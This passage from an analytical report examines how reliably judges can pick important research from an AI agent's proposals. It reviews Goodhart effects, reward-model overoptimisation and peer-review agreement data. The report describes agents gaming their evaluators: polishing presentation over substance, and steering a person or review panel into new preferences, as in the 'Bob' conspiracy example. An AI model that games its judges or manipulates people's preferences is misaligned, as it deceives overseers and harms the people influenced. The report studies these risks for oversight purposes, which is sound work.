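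With 90 units of effort, the agent uses 9 to gain one point of importance and 81 to gain nine points of appeal, which raises its score by 10. Had it used all 90 on importance, it would have gained 3.2 points of importance and its score would have risen by only that much. The assumption that importance takes nine times as much effort as an equal gain in appeal is only an illustration, but rewriting an abstract surely takes much less effort than proving a better theorem.

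Appealing presentation does less harm to the ranking if every proposal has it, because they all get the same bonus and the judges can compare their importance again. The agent has still spent effort on polish, though. Bias toward certain topics does more lasting harm because it affects which research gets done. If an agent has learned to work only on a fashionable topic, even a perfect judge of its finished papers can't select research on other topics, because the agent hasn't done any.

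### Rare but very large errors

Very large errors are extremely rare if errors follow a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are more common. It treats a score as true value plus error and calculates the average true value of everything that scores above a threshold, as that threshold rises. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

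If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the selected items falls back toward that of the whole pool as selection becomes very strict. This happens because an extremely high score, which is the sum of true value and error, most likely comes from one huge error. If the error is independent but has a light enough tail, as a normal distribution does, stricter selection can raise the average true value without limit, provided true value has no upper bound.

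Suppose judges rate the importance of every proposal correctly, except for a random one in 1,000 that they overrate by 10 standard deviations of importance. Proposals that score above 2 have an average importance of about 2.3. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the average to 1.9, because about two in five of the remaining proposals are errors. Above 4 the average is 0.1, and above 5 it is almost exactly zero. Because these errors are all the same size, a threshold far above 10 would start to select for importance again. With heavy-tailed errors, however, there are always larger errors at higher scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar reversal, in which higher scores among the top scores go with lower true values, when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

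Developers often try to limit such problems by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new versions give to each output. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. If a model produces an output scoring 10,000 once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 1. With heavy-tailed errors, such outputs are not very rare to begin with, so the model has to change very little to produce them that often.

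Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light tails. That is reassuring, though both models were small by current standards and an incomplete search could have missed extreme scores. Human judges who score out of ten can make only limited errors. But a cap on scores hides differences in importance, since a solid paper and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might both get 10.

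Even when errors are light-tailed, the highest scores can miss the most important work if the errors depend on importance. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, a score is correct on average at every level of true value, but it is noisy for items within one standard deviation of the mean and exact for the rest. Almost all of the very highest scores then go to fairly ordinary items with large positive errors. Judges of research would have this problem if they could recognise a great result or a worthless one but guessed about everything in between.

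### What happens when training pursues a reward model too far

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured these effects in GPT-3-generation language models. Human labels were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the human judge. It compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those comparisons. They then optimised against the proxies using best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy picks the highest-scoring of n answers, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to produce answers that the proxy scores highly.

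The proxy's score kept rising as they optimised harder, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The constant α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how strongly the errors eventually pull it down. Quality peaks at a distance of α ÷ 2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d.

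In the simple selection model, by contrast, true importance always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushed the answers beyond the kinds the proxy had been trained to score. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. Collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy should also help, but by their calculation this reduces only the later decline, not the regressional loss. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

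Later work found the pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same kind of curve to training methods that learn directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies. Because apologies raised its score, the model in training kept producing them until training collapsed.

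Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Allowing more divergence than the data can support therefore adds no achievable gain and risks over-optimisation. The rule closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It also implies that returns to data diminish steeply, since doubling the gain that 10,000 comparisons can support would take about 10¹⁶ comparisons. The expected maximum m grows in much the same way with the number of proposals, and Aouad and colleagues liken reward optimisation to picking the best of many normal draws using noisy comparisons.

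Gold-model experiments treat the gold model's opinion as the truth, so their curves show how well a proxy copies the judge, not whether the judge is right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap between labels and what people really want. The gap matters for judging importance because if human judges share a bias, the gold score includes it, and the true importance of the selected research could start falling while the gold score is still rising. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and that the curves may not hold for models capable of them.

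### When the agent can change the judge

So far the judge has stayed the same while the agent learned. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose preferences an AI system can change. Standard models of decision-making score every action with one fixed reward function. This model has a separate reward function for each cognitive state the person could be in, where a state includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another, so its designers have to choose which state's reward function to use when scoring those actions.

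In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially values an exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. If each exposure is scored by Bob's values at the time, three exposures total +100, and each later one adds 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, against his original wishes. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system with a long enough planning horizon will make the change.

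The same arithmetic applies to a review panel. Suppose a panel gives every paper on topic A a score of 6. It gives the first two papers on topic B a score of 3, but their introductions lead it to value B more, and it gives later papers on B a score of 8. Over ten papers, an agent would score 60 by working on A and 70 by working on B. An agent that maximises its total score will choose B and accept two low scores to change the panel's taste. It would do so whether the introductions contained a real insight or clever flattery, because the scores are the same. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, where changing the story can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics.

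Choosing a different version of the judge doesn't solve the problem. If only the final opinion counts, the system has an even stronger incentive to change the judge's mind, because the original objections don't count. It would then convert Bob even with just one step. Carroll and colleagues think that standard training from human feedback resembles this, since people rate an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them.

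If only a person's initial opinion counts, the system may try to stop that person from changing their mind. A research agent trained on the judgments of a fixed 2026 panel would have a similar reason to discourage the field from moving beyond the panel's views. Planning only one step ahead rules out slow persuasion but still rewards clickbait, because the reward is immediate and the loss of trust comes later. A more cautious rule allows only policies that every possible version of the person would like at least as much as inaction. In Bob's case, the system then does nothing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found flaws in all of them.

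### Assumptions that real research breaks

Importance is probably not normally distributed, since a few results seem to matter far more than the rest. This could make judging easier, because a very high score is then more likely to reflect real importance. But most of a pool's value may lie in one or two proposals, so an overseer would care about whether the judge found those as well as about the average gain. Finding the best proposal is hard even with normal distributions. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* finds that score and importance need a correlation of about 0.91 for the top-scoring proposal of 100 to have an even chance of being the best. Reaching that correlation takes ten judges if the agreement between them is 0.34 and they share no bias. If half of what they share is bias, the correlation can't rise above 0.71, however many judges there are.

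Proposals from one agent are also not independent of each other. Suppose that three quarters of the variance in importance lies between agents and a quarter between proposals by the same agent. A single unbiased judge choosing the best of one agent's 100 proposals would then gain about 0.42 standard deviations of importance, instead of the 1.46 expected from 100 independent proposals. The gain is smaller because variations on one idea differ less in importance than unrelated ideas do. The importance of projects also doesn't add up. If the ten highest-scoring proposals would all produce the same result, funding all ten is little better than funding one.

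Judges also talk to each other and read the same literature. Discussion may spread good arguments, but it may also spread one member's mistake to the whole panel. Both would raise agreement, but the second would turn noise that averaging could have reduced into shared bias. Bias may also depend on importance. If judges mark down unfamiliar methods, and the most important work tends to use them, the bias partly cancels the effect of importance on the score. The correlation between score and importance in ordinary papers could then greatly overstate how well the same judges would do with exceptional ones.

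The whole model also depends on the consequence view. On the community view, a fully representative panel has no shared bias by definition, so the table's column for no shared bias applies.

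## How far experts agree on the same work

The selection model's agreement figure of 0.34 comes from journal peer review, and the model's results depend heavily on it. If two competent judges give the same work very different scores, an agent trained on those scores gets a weak signal, and whether a proposal succeeds depends on who happens to read it. The most direct way to measure agreement is to send the same papers to two separate committees and compare their decisions. Machine learning researchers have done this twice, both times at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

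### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 the program chairs of the NeurIPS conference, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two committees independently review the same 170 papers, chosen at random from 1,678 submissions. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random and divided the area chairs, who oversee the review of each paper, by hand. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed the process and that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them, or 25.9%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but they had only 22 in common.

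The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with about five times as many papers. They duplicated 10% of submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chairs, who did not know that another copy existed (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). Of the 882 duplicated papers still under consideration when authors received the first reviews, the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. These rates give a kappa of (0.770 − 0.649) ÷ (1 − 0.649), or 0.34, compared with 0.33 for the 2014 experiment.

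The 2021 figure may slightly understate disagreement because it treats 118 papers as agreements after their authors saw the reviews and withdrew them. Without those papers, disagreement rises to 26.6% and kappa falls to 0.31. But many of them had probably received poor reviews from both committees, so the fairest figure lies somewhere in between.

In the result that drew most attention, one 2021 committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, about the same share as in 2014. Rerunning the process with new reviewers would therefore replace about half of the accepted papers, and a rejected paper would have a 14.9% chance of acceptance.

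Many of these disagreements were over borderline papers. The area chairs had marked decisions that could have gone the other way, and treating those as agreements lowers the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. Hurried reading can't explain all of the disagreement either. In a separate survey that year, co-authors ranked the papers they had written together and disagreed about the relative merits of two papers about a third of the time.

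### What happens when the committee is more selective

Beygelzimer and colleagues also looked at how the results would change with a higher or lower bar for acceptance. The last column of the table shows how much less disagreement there was than with committees that choose at random.

| What each committee accepts | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Improvement over random choice |
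|---|---|---|---|
| Only papers chosen for talks or as highlights | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| The actual list, minus its weakest papers | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| The actual list | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| The actual list, plus the strongest rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

At the strictest level, one committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common. A more selective conference would therefore have made more arbitrary choices, while one that accepted somewhat more papers would have been about as consistent as before.

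Committees can agree less on a shorter list even if their judgment is no worse. Their average final scores had a correlation of 0.586. If the scores follow bell curves with that correlation, two lists of the top 22.7% of papers should share about 51% of their entries, which is almost exactly what happened. Two lists of the top 3.1% should share only about 26%, but the actual overlap was 3 papers, or about 11%. That gap could be chance, since so few papers were involved. It could also be because the committees chose highlights partly for their interest to a broad audience, which is closer to importance than to soundness and may be more subjective.

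Picking the best of an agent's 100 proposals falls at the strict end of this table, so a second judge would probably pick a different winner. The choice still has value because both winners could be well above average, and in the selection model they usually are. But neither the agent nor anyone else should read much into one proposal winning and another coming fifth.

### What became of the 2014 papers

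Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with citations. For the 414 accepted papers they located, the correlation between a paper's average score and the logarithm of its citation count was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so the scores did not detectably predict which papers would be influential. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced that had appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores did tend to get more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

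That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation. Citations are also an imperfect measure of importance.

Committees can also appear to agree more on rejections than on acceptances simply because rejections are more common. In 2021 each committee confirmed about 85% of the other's rejections but only 49% of its acceptances. Committees choosing at random would have confirmed about 77% of rejections and 23% of acceptances. In both cases the real committees were about a third of the way from random choice to perfect agreement.

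*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* found that pairs of grant reviewers agreed on whether to recommend funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. However, the reviewers' scores differed more on the poorer applications.

### How discussion can make a panel look more reliable

Cortes and Lawrence also split each 2014 score into three parts and estimated the variance of each: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper (1.28), the reviewer's general severity (0.24), and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper (1.27). After correcting for severity, about half of the variation in scores came from personal opinion. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.50, or 0.46 if severity counts as noise, and both figures are well above 0.34.

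But this breakdown predicts more agreement between the committees than there was. If the reviewers' personal opinions were independent, the average scores of two groups of three would have a correlation of 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27 ÷ 3), or 0.75. The measured correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, so some of what looked like a shared view of a paper's quality was shared only within that committee. In 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after authors responded and reviewers discussed the papers.

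Grant review is a more extreme example. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the research proposed. Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement in their slides for the NIH, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers. After each panel discussed the applications, alpha rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05, about the level of chance.

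The slightly negative figure shows how misleading agreement after a discussion can be, though with only 25 applications it doesn't show that discussion made matters worse. Someone watching a single panel would have seen its members converge and might have thought they had found the right answer. In terms of the selection model, discussion had turned some of the noise into an error that the whole panel shared. To learn how reliable their judges are, overseers should collect scores before the judges talk to each other.

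One of the researchers in this experiment, quoted in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), said that individual reviewers were internally consistent but differed in how they translated the number of weaknesses into a score. So two reviewers can find the same faults in a proposal and still disagree about how much those faults matter.

*Research Funding*, an article that argues for awarding grants partly by lottery, cites a 1981 study by Cole and colleagues, which found that an applicant's success at the US National Science Foundation depended largely on which reviewers they happened to get. The article also describes a statistical analysis of 18,959 NIH proposals, which estimated that reviewers' biases affected about a quarter of funding decisions.

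### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS-style experiments take a lot of extra reviewing, and Huang (2026) writes in *The Review Lottery* that those of 2014 and 2021 are still the only direct measurements of their kind. Huang therefore tried to estimate the same quantity from ordinary review records. The data cover 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews from nine years of ICLR, another large machine learning conference, which makes its reviews public.

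Huang first estimated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between papers and how much from differences between reviewers of the same paper. Differences between papers accounted for 38% to 58%, depending on the year. Huang then used the conference's real decisions to estimate how a paper's scores translate into acceptance or rejection. Finally, Huang simulated two new committees for every paper and found that they disagreed 20% to 25% of the time, with no robust trend between 2017 and 2025, even though submissions grew about 24-fold.

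The method predicts that committees would disagree on 21.9% of papers at NeurIPS 2021, with four reviewers per paper. The actual figure, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6%, so Huang's estimates for ICLR are probably too low. One reason is that the public scores were recorded after reviewers had discussed the papers, so the model counts the reviewers' influence on each other as part of a paper's quality.

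It is also unclear whether reviewing has become noisier. In simulations with two reviewers per committee, disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. But authors have become much more likely to withdraw papers during review, which changes the mix of papers that get a decision. When Huang included withdrawn papers, the rise fell to 0.21 points a year, too small to distinguish from no change.

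*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) measured agreement differently, by checking how often two independent sets of reviewers would rank a pair of papers from the same conference in the same order. Across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences between 2017 and 2025, the two sets agreed 61.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

That is roughly compatible with a committee disagreement rate of 23%, though it sounds much worse. If scores follow bell curves with a correlation of r between judges, two judges put a random pair of papers in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π, with the angle in radians. A probability of 61% corresponds to an r of about 0.34. The match with the figure for journals is probably partly luck, since real scores often tie and the two papers in a pair usually had different reviewers. Still, it suggests that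 individual reviewers agree about as little at recent computer science conferences as they did at journals in earlier decades.

### Journals and grant funders

The journal figure comes from a meta-analysis by Bornmann and colleagues, who combined 70 measures of agreement from 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts. Besides the intraclass correlation of 0.34, they found an average kappa of 0.17. The two numbers describe similar levels of agreement, but kappa is lower because turning scores into a few categories throws away information. Two judges whose scores have a correlation of 0.34, and who each accept the top 22.7% of papers, have a kappa of about 0.19.

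The estimate of 0.34 may be too high. It comes from models that allow the true level of agreement to vary from study to study. A simpler model assumes one true level, which gives large studies much more weight, and produces an estimate of 0.23. Larger studies tended to report lower agreement, as did studies that described their rating scale. Bornmann and colleagues conclude that reports of high agreement are less credible than reports of low agreement. If the selection model uses 0.23, one unbiased judge's pick from 100 proposals would gain 1.20 standard deviations of importance instead of 1.46.

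The NeurIPS experiments suggest a figure between these two. Committees of four, the usual size in 2021, would reach a correlation of 0.586 if a single reviewer had a reliability of about 0.26. For committees of three, the 2014 correlation of 0.55 implies a reliability of about 0.29. These figures are better guides than the 0.50 estimated from scores within committees, because the two committees could not influence each other.

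Grant reviewers do no better. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The intraclass correlation for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders. They also cite a figure of 0.26 for the Austrian Science Fund, from a study of 23,414 ratings by Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*. The reliability of an average of n independent reviews is

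reliability of the average = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of a single review. Researchers often treat 0.75 as good. By this formula, the Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach it, and on average they used between three and five.

Choosing more expert reviewers may not increase agreement. Contrary to their prediction, Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers selected for their knowledge of the subject disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15% of the average disagreement. This may be because specialists know of more things to disagree about, or because they get the hardest applications. Reviewers with more responsibility for studying an application in depth disagreed about 6% less. Disagreement was highest in the humanities and lowest in mathematics and the natural sciences, but the gap was only 0.07 points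 on a seven-point scale.

Some studies find high agreement among grant reviewers. For example, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement about applications for European research fellowships and training networks, even before reviewers met to discuss them. The way agreement was measured may explain this. If nearly all applications are good, reviewers can give them similar high scores and still disagree completely about which is best.

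Reviewers at the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, differed from the average score for an application by only 0.54 points, the smallest distance of the four funders. They also had the lowest intraclass correlation, 0.18, because the applications differed so little in score. Close scores are reassuring if the aim is to set a minimum standard, but an overseer ranking an agent's proposals needs judges who agree on how the proposals differ.

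### Severity and taste

Averages like these don't show how judges differ. A judge's harshness is easy to correct for, but unusual taste is not. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, tried to separate the two using 239,521 ratings of 193,128 papers by 12,649 judges. The ratings come from H1 Connect, a service on which invited experts recommend published papers in biology and medicine, rating each one good, very good or exceptional.

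In the first model, each rating depends on the paper's general standing and the judge's general severity. Judges accounted for 26% of the variance and papers for 18%, with the rest unexplained, so a typical rating depended more on the judge than on the paper. The intraclass correlation is 0.18 if severity counts as noise. If severity is left out, it is 0.24 (0.18 ÷ 0.74), close to the lower of the two figures for journals.

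Ward and colleagues then added each paper's journal to the analysis. Journals accounted for 5% of the variance, and the papers' share fell from 18% to 10%, while the judges' share hardly changed. One would expect this if some journals publish better papers on average and judges don't have strong personal favourites among journals.

The most detailed model estimates pattern noise, or differences in judges' taste. Judges on H1 Connect can label a paper as, for example, a "new finding", "technical advance" or "controversial". Ward and colleagues condensed these labels into six underlying factors and allowed the weight of each factor to vary by judge. In this model, differences in severity made up 11.5% of the variance and differences in weights 49.5%, so judges accounted for 61% in total. Papers and journals together accounted for 7%.

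A model with so many adjustable weights could fit random noise. To test this, Ward and colleagues shuffled the factor scores, so that each rating was paired with the labels from some other rating, and fitted the model again. They kept each set of labels together to avoid unrealistic combinations. The weights' share of the variance fell from 49% to 0.6%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if they had only been fitting noise. The link between labels and ratings is therefore real, and it differs from judge to judge.

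However, the test doesn't show that the link reflects taste in papers, because the judge who gave the rating also chose the labels. Suppose one judge uses "technical advance" only for papers they love, and another uses it for any paper with a new method. The model would give the two judges different weights even if they valued technical advances equally, and shuffling would destroy that pattern too. A better test would use labels from someone other than the judge.

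The 61% figure also looks too high. Ward and colleagues report that the whole model, including papers, journals and judges, explains about 42% of the variance in ratings, so judges alone can't explain 61%. The percentages seem to be shares of the summed variances of all the model's components. A judge's weight on a factor affects ratings only as much as the factor varies, so adding the variances of the weights can exaggerate their effect. Consistent with this, the shares for severity and for papers and journals both roughly halved once the model included the weights. The first model's comparison of 26% with 18% doesn't have this problem.

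Even that comparison might not hold for other kinds of review. Judges on H1 Connect choose which papers to recommend, so a judge who recommends only exceptional papers will look lenient. The papers have also already passed peer review and been chosen by an expert, and a three-point scale can't distinguish them finely. All of this reduces the share of the variation in scores that comes from the papers. The same judges would probably agree more if the pool included bad papers. But an overseer choosing among the best work of a capable research agent may have a pool much like H1 Connect's.

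Severity seems to matter less on organised panels. At NeurIPS in 2014 it made up only about 9% of the variance in scores. In the Norwegian data, Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing each reviewer's general leniency or strictness would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. They also found that stable differences between reviewers explain just 3.1% of the variance in disagreement, meaning how far a score falls from the average for that application. The H1 Connect result is a share of a different quantity, so the two need not conflict. A reviewer who loves bold proposals and dislikes cautious ones may be no further from the average overall than anyone else, so the 3.1% would not include this kind of difference.

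Correcting for severity is therefore easy but may achieve little. Most of the disagreement comes from how particular reviewers respond to particular pieces of work. Some of it is stable taste, which overseers could in principle estimate and reweight, and some is a passing mood or a slip. None of these studies had judges score the same work twice, so their data can't separate the two.

Ward and colleagues also looked for bias related to gender and country. It explained less than 1% of the variance, and they conclude that "the problem is noise, not bias". That conclusion holds for the biases they tested. But their model would count a bias that nearly all judges share as real quality, so some of the 18% of the variance attributed to the papers could be shared bias.

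### Whether importance is harder to agree on than correctness

Most of these scores combine several judgments, including whether the methods are sound, the writing is clear and the result matters. Since machines can take over some of the checks on correctness, it would help people overseeing research agents to know how reliably experts judge importance alone. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) offer a rare comparison in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, although they had experts rate the criticism in reviews, not the research.

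In one study, 45 scientists judged whether each of 2,960 separate points of criticism was correct. The points came from the journals' own reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, and from reviews by three AI models. The scientists rated each correct point as significant, marginally significant or not significant, depending on whether dealing with it would improve the paper. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist did the same work independently. The two agreed on the correctness of a point 85.8% of the time and on its significance 59.9% of the time.

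This isn't a fair comparison, though it seems to show that significance is much harder to agree on than correctness. Significance had three options and correctness only two, so there were more ways to disagree about significance. Most points were also correct, which makes it easy to agree on correctness by chance. Statistics that adjust for chance are supposed to deal with this, but here they give conflicting answers. The results for points written by human reviewers were as follows.

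| Judgment | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the point is correct | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| How significant it is | 60.2% | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Kappa shows the scientists agreeing less about correctness than about significance, while AC1, an alternative developed by the statistician Kilem Gwet, shows them agreeing much more about correctness.

The two statistics differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Suppose two judges each call 90% of points correct. If they decided at random at that rate, they would both say "correct" 81% of the time and both say "incorrect" 1%, for a total agreement of 82%. Their actual agreement of 84.7% is barely higher, and kappa is (0.847 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.15. AC1 assumes that judges who nearly always give the same answer are mostly recognising easy cases and that few of their agreements come from guessing. With two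 options, it sets chance agreement at 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. AC1 is then (0.847 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18), or 0.81. Both results are close to the real figures for correctness. Ratings of significance were spread more evenly over the three levels, so the choice of statistic makes less difference there.

Whether to use AC1 or kappa depends on the purpose. The high AC1 can reassure an author who wants to know whether to take a typical criticism seriously, because two experts will usually both call it correct. For someone who wants to catch the bad points, the low kappa is a concern. In the example, when one judge calls a point incorrect, the other agrees only about 24% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

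The choice of statistic can also change whether peer review as a whole looks reliable. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues for Gwet's AC1 over Cohen's kappa and finds that reviewers at a German medical journal agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection. It proposes that researchers reconsider the common view that peer review is unreliable. But an overseer trying to pick out a few exceptional projects has the same problem as someone looking for rare errors. Judges who agree that most projects are ordinary may still disagree about which ones are exceptional, and a high AC1 could hide this.

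Kim and colleagues also report figures for points written by AI reviewers, and for these the statistics are consistent. Kappa was 0.47 for correctness and 0.22 for significance. With human and AI points combined, it was 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. The study somewhat supports the idea that significance is harder to agree on, but the result depends on who wrote the points and how one adjusts for chance.

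It is even weaker evidence about the importance of research itself. A criticism is significant if it helps to improve a paper, and a trivial paper can have many significant flaws. The scientists also rated significance only for points they had already judged correct. A direct comparison would need separate scores for the importance and the soundness of the same research. The NIH now asks reviewers to score the importance of proposed research from 1 to 9, separately from their assessment of its rigour and feasibility, so its records could eventually make that comparison possible.

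### Machine reviewers that agree with each other

Replacing people with language models would be an easy way to raise agreement, if that were the only aim. *APRES* (2026) repeated the design of the NeurIPS experiments with committees of models instead of people. The model committees were more consistent than the human ones, especially when the models came from the same family, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3.

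Cortes and Lawrence had already explained why greater consistency might not be an improvement. If two committees both accepted papers based on the number of references in each, their decisions would be perfectly consistent and mostly wrong. They add that when some errors are inevitable, variation between judges can be good, because it stops the same type of paper from being wrongly rejected every time.

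Some evidence suggests that language models share tendencies that human experts don't. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had several models score Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The models' scores correlated with each other at 0.34 on average, but with the experts' scores at only 0.22. The study used medium-sized models because a funder could run them on its own computers, and stronger models might match the experts better.

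Kim and colleagues found the same kind of overlap in AI reviewers' comments. When they compared points from two different AI reviewers of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made essentially the same criticism, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The best AI reviewer's points were also better on average than those of the top-rated human reviewer, so the overlap may partly reflect a shared ability to find the main problems. But three human reviewers who notice different things can cover more of a paper than three who notice the same things, even though they would score lower on a measure of agreement.

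## Later influence as a standard: reviewers' forecasts and models trained on the record

One way to check a panel for shared bias is to look at what the work later led to. Researchers usually measure this by counting citations, which exist for millions of papers and come from far more people than the original reviewers. Citations are a rough measure because people also cite papers to criticise them or because everyone else does. Some studies use citations to check reviewers' forecasts. Others, mostly from 2026, leave reviewers out and train AI models on the citation record.

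### Influential papers that journals rejected

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The three journals accepted 62 of them, and other journals later published 757 of the rest, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*. The accepted papers got more citations on average, but the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers.

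The accepted papers made up only 62 of the 819 that were eventually published, or 7.6%. If the journals had chosen at random, there would have been about a one in three chance of missing all 14. The result is poor evidence that they were biased against the best papers. It does suggest that they weren't very good at finding them, because if accepted papers had been three times as likely as rejected ones to end up in the top 14, the chance of finding none there would have been about 5%.

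Reviewers also played little part in these rejections, because editors turned down 12 of the 14 manuscripts without sending them out for review. Editors rejected 722 manuscripts this way in total. Some people took the study to show that reviewers dislike radical new work, but Statsguy objects in *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?* that the study has no data on reviewers' attitudes to such work.

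*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* gives a more favourable picture. It compares papers that one journal had rejected with the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Averaged across the rejecting journals, the rejected papers received only 40.3% as many citations. The first journal's decision therefore helped predict citations even among papers that a second journal had accepted. Journals may still sort ordinary papers fairly well but miss the few most important ones.

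Acceptance can also cause citations, because more people read a leading journal. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes how Card and DellaVigna dealt with this by counting citations to rejected papers as well as accepted ones, which was possible because economists often post drafts before publication. Papers with better recommendations were more likely to be among the 2% most cited. Even among the rejected papers, higher scores went with more citations, so the reviewers were forecasting citations and not only causing them.

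### Grant scores and what the grants produced

For grants, the two largest analyses used the same data and reached opposite conclusions. Nintil's *Grant peer review* opens its case for peer review with Li and Agha (2015), who linked the review scores of 137,215 NIH project grants to later publications, citations and patents. They compared grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's publication record, career stage, past grants and institution. A score one standard deviation worse was still associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and about 22% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1%. The difference in top papers indicates that reviewers were doing more than screening out weak projects.

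Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, kept only the 102,740 grants that scored in the top 20%, because the NIH now rarely funds anything below that. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variance in citations. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% and let a lottery choose among them.

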